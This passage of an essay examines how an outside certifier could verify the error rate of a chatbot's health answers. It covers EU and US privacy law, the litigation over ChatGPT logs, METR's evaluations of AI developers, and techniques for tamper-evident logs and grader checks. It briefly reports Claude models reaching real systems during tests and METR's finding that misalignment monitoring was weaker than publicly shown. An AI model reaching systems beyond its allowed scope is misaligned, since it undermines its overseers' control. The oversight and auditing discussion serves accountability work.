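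Whether de-identified text counts as personal data can also depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, was deciding whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It collected their comments, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023. The Court of Justice set the lower court's judgment aside, as it explains in *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025).

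Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) sets out three holdings:

- A person's opinions relate to that person, so they can be personal data.
- Coded data is not always personal data for a recipient, even if it is for the organisation that holds the key.
- The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data.

Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) states that the duty to name recipients depends on the collecting organisation's viewpoint, regardless of whether the recipient could identify anyone. *EDPS v SRB* concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data in the same words.

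The ruling helps an outside auditor less than it might seem to. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* (2025), the test includes whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. Shareholders' comments about a bank probably contain few clues to who wrote them, but a health conversation may contain many. The auditor would have a much stronger case that the text is not personal data if its staff read it in a secure room without internet access, could not copy it and were contractually barred from identifying anyone. The same text might well be personal data again if they read it on a laptop with a web-connected language model.

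The European Commission has proposed to write this relative approach into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, would clarify that information isn't personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. It would also confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. EU data-protection authorities have urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the package and can rewrite or drop either change, so a certifier should design its audit to be lawful without these changes.

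### Purposes, interests and health data

If the text is personal data, the developer needs a legal basis for using it and can't reuse it for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Checking whether an answer was right is close to the reason the user asked the question, so the purposes are probably compatible. The GDPR also treats scientific research as a compatible purpose if there are suitable safeguards. An audit could reasonably count as research if its method and results are published, but the case is much weaker for a private check used only in advertising.

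The most likely legal basis is legitimate interests. The developer has to identify a genuine interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. Accurate health answers are easy to defend as an interest. Showing need is harder, because staged tests, known-answer questions and donated histories intrude less. The developer would have to explain that none of these gives the error rate for its ordinary users. The balance depends on how sensitive the conversations are, what users would reasonably expect and how well the developer protects them. Users also have a right to object, but those who don't know about the audit are unlikely to use it.

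The GDPR forbids using health data, even for legitimate interests, unless one of a short list of exceptions also applies. The most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and research under an EU or national law with suitable safeguards. National laws differ, so the same audit could be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that health data includes the details people enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online, even if the medicines don't require a prescription. A question about ibuprofen and lisinopril would very probably count too.

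Users' explicit consent does not cover the other people they discuss. In the painkiller example, the daughter can consent to the use of her own data, but the conversation is about her father's blood pressure, and he may not know that she asked. People often consult chatbots about their parents, partners and children, so an audit that relied only on users' consent would still use other people's health information without their permission.

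### The American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Its main health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds healthcare providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them, so it usually doesn't cover what someone types into a consumer chatbot. Where HIPAA applies, one accepted way to de-identify a record is to remove 18 kinds of identifiers, including birth dates (except the year) and most places smaller than a state. Removing these identifiers from Martin's conversation about the shingles vaccine would remove the facts that show the answer was wrong.

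State laws fill some of the gap. California exempts de-identified data from most of its privacy law if the company holding it takes reasonable steps to prevent re-identification, publicly commits not to attempt it and binds recipients to the same rules. Washington State's My Health My Data Act protects identifiable health information that HIPAA doesn't cover. A company generally needs separate consent to share it unless sharing is necessary to provide a service the person requested. The act also requires a separate privacy policy for health data. Anthropic linked to one in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*.

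Research ethics rules are even looser for de-identified records. The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, generally doesn't apply to a study of existing records if the researchers can't readily identify anyone. A university team could therefore often read de-identified conversations without asking the users, and the rule usually doesn't cover research that a company funds itself.

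### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

In a copyright case, American judges have had to decide whether outsiders may read users' conversations on a large scale. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models without permission, and other news organisations brought similar claims. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs because they alleged that its answers reproduced their work.

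In May 2025 the news organisations proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked the court for 120 million, but settled for the 20 million OpenAI had offered. According to OpenAI's court objection (2025), they chose the conversations from a list of metadata. OpenAI told users in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and API customers. Anderson Kill, a law firm, notes that it also excluded temporary and deleted chats.

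The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. The news organisations wanted all 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to search them and supply only those related to the plaintiffs' articles. The plaintiffs estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

OpenAI argued that the rest were irrelevant and often deeply personal, and that removing names would not make them safe. It noted that in 2006 two *Times* reporters had identified a woman from supposedly anonymous search queries published by AOL. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had relied partly on a case in which Anthropic produced a sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered that sample. It also said that Anthropic's records were single prompts with their answers, whereas a whole conversation reveals more, according to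 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. Whole conversations do reveal more, but auditors often need them to tell what an answer means.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026 (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) explains that even conversations containing none of the plaintiffs' articles are relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Fair use is an American rule that permits some copying without permission, and it depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the originals. Those conversations can show whether ChatGPT competes with the articles. An audit similarly needs the conversations without errors, because an error rate is calculated over all the conversations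 sampled.

Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found three safeguards adequate: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting use of the material. OpenAI had relied on an earlier ruling about wiretapped phone calls, which Stein distinguished because ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. The distinction is fair in law but a weak answer to the ethical objection, since people who confide in a chatbot haven't agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read what they wrote.

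OpenAI said that only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and technical consultants would see the conversations. According to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI complied with the order under controls meant to stop the lawyers and consultants from copying irrelevant material.

De-identification also caused a dispute. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* that ten days after Stein's ruling, Wang called OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less. A developer under audit has an interest in removing too much, and may also do so out of honest caution. Excessive redaction weakens the evidence in either case, so a certifier should approve the redaction rules in advance and test them on a sample.

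In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and to agree with the plaintiffs on how to de-identify them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text.

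In July the plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleges that OpenAI already had stores of de-identified, searchable logs and misdescribed them, which forced the plaintiffs to accept the smaller sample. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and part of an effort to invade users' privacy, according to *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that one possible penalty would bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion yet. It also had not decided the fair use question by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

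The orders rest on rules about evidence in a lawsuit, so they give a certifier no right to see anyone's conversations. But they show that a developer can de-identify and hand over tens of millions of conversations when it has to. The audit in the health example is far smaller. At eight claims per answer, its 200,000 machine-graded claims would come from about 25,000 answers, and experts would need to read at most 10,000 of those.

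### Who may check the health answers

If the developer grades October's health answers itself and some of the users live in the EU, it should tell users before October that software will check health answers for accuracy. It should also let them refuse through a setting separate from the one for training, and write down why it needs real conversations and how it weighed the users' interests. The grader can then read the original conversations and record its verdicts. Afterward, the developer strips the text and publishes only the rates.

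That would probably satisfy the ordinary rules, but for health data the developer also needs explicit consent or a research law that covers the audit. De-identifying the conversations first doesn't remove this requirement, because the developer has to process health data to de-identify it. Consent is easier to arrange, but it limits the certificate to people who agreed and doesn't cover relatives they mention, such as the father. The developer could drop every question about another person, but that would remove a large and important group of answers. A suitable national research law is therefore the better route where one exists.

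In the United States, a developer that grades its own AI's answers under a privacy policy that mentions research is probably within the law in most states. It should get separate legal advice about Washington and states with similar health-data laws.

An outside certifier's legal duties depend on who decides what to measure. If the certifier only follows the developer's instructions, EU law treats it as a processor, a contractor that needs no legal basis of its own, but then it is not very independent. A certifier that chooses the sample, the grader and the pass mark is probably a controller, which needs its own legal basis for using any personal data.

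The certifier could avoid much of this by working only with stripped text in a secure room. Under the SRB ruling, the text might then not be personal data for the certifier. The developer would still have to tell users about the recipient, or at least the kind of recipient, when it collected their data. A notice published in November would come too late for October's conversations, so the certifier should settle the wording before the audit period starts. A cleaner option is to let the certifier control the grader but see only totals. Experts would then read conversations from users who have expressly agreed.

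The certifier should also keep as little text as possible, because courts can demand stored conversations. In lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada, a federal judge in California ordered on 3 December 2026 that most of one identified user's ChatGPT conversations go on the public record. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that a federal law on stored communications required secrecy. An audit is unlikely to hold such evidence, but a certifier can't promise users that nobody else will see its copies.

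### Auditing without individual notice

A developer could message every user whose conversation is in the sample or publish one general notice. Individual messages sound more respectful, but sending them requires the developer to keep the link between conversations and accounts that de-identification is meant to remove. If the messages ask for permission, many people will probably ignore them, and the AI's error rate in the conversations of those who agree may differ from its error rate in everyone else's.

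The audit also benefits the people whose conversations it uses, and an automated check that produces only totals intrudes very little on each person's privacy. The developer already runs software over the same conversations to find policy violations and improve its products. It would be odd for privacy to allow those uses but prevent a check on whether people had received dangerous answers. Law professor Matthew Sag made a related point about the *Times* case in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying that the order would let the plaintiffs analyse the conversations but would not make them public. Sag later filed a brief supporting fair use, so he was not hostile to OpenAI's side.

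Opponents argue that even harmless uses need permission when the material is this private. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* objects that nobody asked or notified the people whose conversations the *Times* would receive. It cites an analysis that found more than 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers in conversations people had shared by link, and argues that the details left after redaction would often still identify someone. People who can't tell when outsiders are reading may also leave things out. A man who doesn't mention his kidney disease will get worse advice about painkillers, so a careless audit could make a chatbot's answers less safe.

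These objections apply much more strongly to human readers than to software that reports totals. It seems fair to me to run the automated check with a prominent general notice and a working opt-out, wherever health-data law allows it.

The developer should ask users directly for consent before a pharmacist or doctor reads their conversations. Asking them would not reveal the audit to the model.

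## What an external certifier could see and verify

Even when users consent to experts reading their health conversations, the developer decides what an outside certifier sees. The more the developer withholds, the weaker the claim the certifier can sign.

### Levels of access

This table applies five levels of access to a chatbot's answers to health questions in October.

| What the certifier gets | The strongest statement it could sign |
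|---|---|
| Published figures | "The developer reports that 0.8% of claims were false, and we found no inconsistency in its figures." |
| The method and the grader's instructions | "The developer's method would measure the error rate properly if the developer followed it as described." |
| Totals from the certifier's own grader, run on the developer's systems | "Our grader marked 1.2% of claims false. Allowing for its mistakes on other conversations, we estimate that 0.8% were." |
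| A de-identified sample, read in a secure room | "Experts checked 10,000 claims drawn at random from the developer's log. We are 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the claims in the log were false." |
| Continuous access | "The error rate has stayed below 1% every month since October, through two changes of model." |

A certifier who sees only published figures can catch arithmetic errors, but not a figure that is accurate but misleading. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of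 the private indicators. A developer could similarly advertise "below 1%" for a chatbot with an estimated error rate of 0.98% and an upper bound of 1.2%.

An outsider who can see the method can reject a weak argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with problems in its sample size and framing. For the health certificate, the certifier could test the grader's instructions on conversations it supplies and find, for example, that the grader mistakes the father's lisinopril for paracetamol. But the certifier couldn't tell whether the developer had used those instructions on all of October's answers, or on any of them.

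Anthropic has let three research groups put questions to its usage-analysis tool and see the resulting categories, which is close to the next level of access. A certifier that ran its own grader would also control what counts as a false claim. It still couldn't tell from the total number of flags which ones were false alarms, so it would need experts to check the grader on conversations from users who had agreed to the review.

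In a secure room, experts can also find the errors the grader missed. The main limit is their time, since checking 10,000 claims takes almost 1,700 hours. By comparison, METR's largest assessment of Anthropic in 2026 took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 hours.

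Continuous access would let the certifier notice a week of less truthful answers or an unannounced update and withdraw the certificate. It would also give the developer more chances to learn which mistakes the certifier's grader overlooks.

The most practical arrangement for health answers is probably weekly totals from the certifier's own grader, backed by experts' checks of consenting users' conversations.

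### What developers have given outsiders

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that the company can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers conduct narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish.

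But even METR cannot see customer data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. If that data includes users' conversations, as it presumably does, the deepest access Anthropic offers excludes the most important evidence for a truthfulness certificate.

METR published three reviews of Anthropic that autumn, all under earlier terms. For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing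 examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR saw much more for its November assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the multiple could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

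METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

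Readers of the November assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards on that basis. She also thinks talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly verify or falsify. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model won't escape human control, but it applies much less to the health certificate, because an outsider could disprove the statement that fewer than 1% of October's claims were false. The supporting numbers also reveal little about how the developer trains its models. A certifier's contract should therefore rule out redactions of the error rate, its interval, the sample size and the number of attempts.

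OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms for a team of six that will spend four months inside the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A certifier could use the same rule for statements it can't check, such as "we removed nothing from the log".

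These first OpenAI assessments concern models during training and internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also examined agents that the companies use internally. Neither project measures how often models tell ordinary users something false. The news organisations' lawyers and consultants needed a court order to obtain millions of ChatGPT conversations.

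### Legal routes

A certifier has few legal options if a developer turns it away. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to make them appropriately accurate and to monitor their performance after release. A general chatbot usually falls outside that category if its developer doesn't offer it for medical use.

The European Commission has had further powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. But it can use these powers only to check compliance with the act or investigate systemic risks, such as help with building biological weapons. The act provides for access to the model and its source code, but doesn't give a private certifier any right to see users' conversations.

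Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets approved researchers obtain internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, which include harm to public health. False answers about medicines could plausibly qualify. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge, so a university team could apply but a company that sells certificates probably couldn't.

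It is less clear whether Article 40 covers chatbots. It applies only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. X is one, so researchers could request data on Grok's replies there. A standalone chatbot doesn't fit the law's definition of a platform well, because it doesn't spread users' posts to the public. Its search feature might count as a search engine, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. If the Commission designated only that feature, Article 40 might still not cover answers the chatbot gives without searching.

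The main American route to external auditing is voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling that pledge, according to thezvi, although they don't cover the accuracy of ChatGPT's ordinary answers. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts cited by NDTV see as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

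None of these routes obliges a developer to have the truthfulness of its ordinary answers checked. For now, a certifier needs a contract.

### Trusting a sample the certifier does not hold

If the contract lets the developer keep October's health answers on its own machines and show the certifier only a sample, a dishonest developer could replace bad answers with better ones before handing them over. The certifier can prevent this by making the developer commit to a fixed log before anyone draws the sample.

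1. The developer adds a secret random number to each record and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a short message and confirming it by its fingerprint.
2. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one remains. It publishes that one.
3. The certifier selects records with random numbers that neither side could have predicted, such as the results of a later public lottery.
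4. For each selected record, the developer supplies the text, its secret number and the other fingerprints needed to recompute the published one. For a log of 10 million records, that means about 24 fingerprints.

If the developer has changed the record, the results won't match. Web browsers use the same construction to check public logs of website certificates. Publishing a new fingerprint every night would leave the developer little time to edit the log before the fingerprint is published.

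This method can't detect conversations that were never logged, and even an honest developer may not know what is missing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where Claude had reached real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found only while assembling material for METR. One of them contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

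The certifier can test whether the log is complete by holding conversations through ordinary accounts and later checking that they are in it. If the developer had left out a random 5% of conversations, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 60 planted conversations was missing. The test would be much less useful if the developer removed only answers that its own grader had marked false, so the certifier should include questions that the chatbot tends to get wrong.

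Users may also delete conversations after the developer has committed to the log. The certifier should count the selected records that the developer can't produce, because even a few missing records could change the result. If the error rate in the available records is 0.8% and the missing ones contain 0.2% of the sampled claims, the overall rate could be as high as about 1%.

#### Confirming the model version

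A genuine record still doesn't prove which model wrote the answer. The developer could have used a stronger model for health questions in October, or labelled the records with the wrong version. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a research prototype that addresses this with cryptography. The developer commits to a model once and can then prove that this model produced a particular reply, without revealing its weights (the numbers that define the model).

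Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prover handles about 110 tokens (word fragments) per second on one high-end chip, and that checking a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Creating a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally. That is far too much for every answer, but an audit needs proofs only for its sample. At these speeds, one chip would take about 65 hours to create proofs for 25,000 answers, and checking them would take about 118 hours. A leading model would probably need longer, since the test model uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token.

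The larger obstacle is that FlashProve works on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinarily generated replies matched that version's top choice at every position. A strict check would therefore reject answers that really came from the model, and looser checks give weaker assurance. Anthropic has not announced any use of FlashProve in its commercial services. Until a developer adopts something similar, the certifier has to rely on a signed statement about model versions and on comparisons with answers from its own accounts. Even a perfect proof wouldn't show that the question came from a real user.

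#### Checking that the grader ran properly

A certifier that receives only totals also needs to check that its grader worked properly. It could add 100 invented conversations with known errors to the batch, and identify them only after the developer has committed to the verdicts. A grader that normally catches 84% of false claims should flag about 84 of them. If it flags 65, someone has changed the grader or its instructions, or the web pages it relies on are unavailable. The test covers only the kinds of error that the certifier thought to include. A developer that knows its own log could also pick out the added conversations and treat them differently.

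Running the grader in secure hardware, which even the machine's operator can't look into, makes that much harder. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program that ran, and the certifier checks this against the program it approved. The program can also recompute the fingerprints, so the developer can't swap in a log other than the one it committed to. However, the developer may physically possess the machine, which makes tampering easier.

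### Developers' objections

Privacy is the most serious objection to sharing conversations, but it applies least to a grader that returns only totals. Sheahan and Carroll suggest protecting users another way, by having developers compare their private data with public collections of conversations that users agreed to share. Outsiders would then know how far to trust the public collections. They would still rely on the developer's comparison, so this approach would suit research better than certification.

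Developers also worry about trade secrets. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument about training methods, but a fact-checker needs only the conversation, the model version and the sources the chatbot used. It does not need the chain of thought, which a competitor might want to train on.

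The security objection has some merit, because attackers can target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying but failing to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but regarded both incidents as near misses. A certifier that never takes conversations off the developer's premises holds much less data that attackers could steal.

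A large developer could manage the cost. Having experts check 10,000 claims would cost about $250,000, assuming a rate of $150 an hour. A small developer might be able to afford that once a year but not every month. An audit would also take up the developer's staff time. Two of Anthropic's leading specialists on measuring AI's effect on research met frequently with METR and spent substantial time collecting data for it. A truthfulness audit would mainly need engineers who know how the logs work, and most of their effort would go into the first audit.

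### Who appoints and pays the certifier

Anthropic compares its scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

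Authority seems the most important point, because a bank can't turn its examiners away. METR has avoided one common conflict of interest. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's goodwill to keep its access. Donations are also an uncertain way to fund thousands of hours of routine checking every year.

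Pollution audits in Gujarat, India, offer some evidence on a better arrangement. Factories there chose and paid their own emissions auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors systematically recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. In a randomised experiment, other factories had auditors chosen at random, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

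A developer that wants a certificate for "fewer than 1%" would put similar pressure on its certifier to find 0.9%. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that pays the certifiers, and a public body would assign each developer a certifier at random for a fixed term. A second certifier would recheck some of the claims. A developer could still refuse to take part, but it couldn't replace a certifier that found 1.3%.
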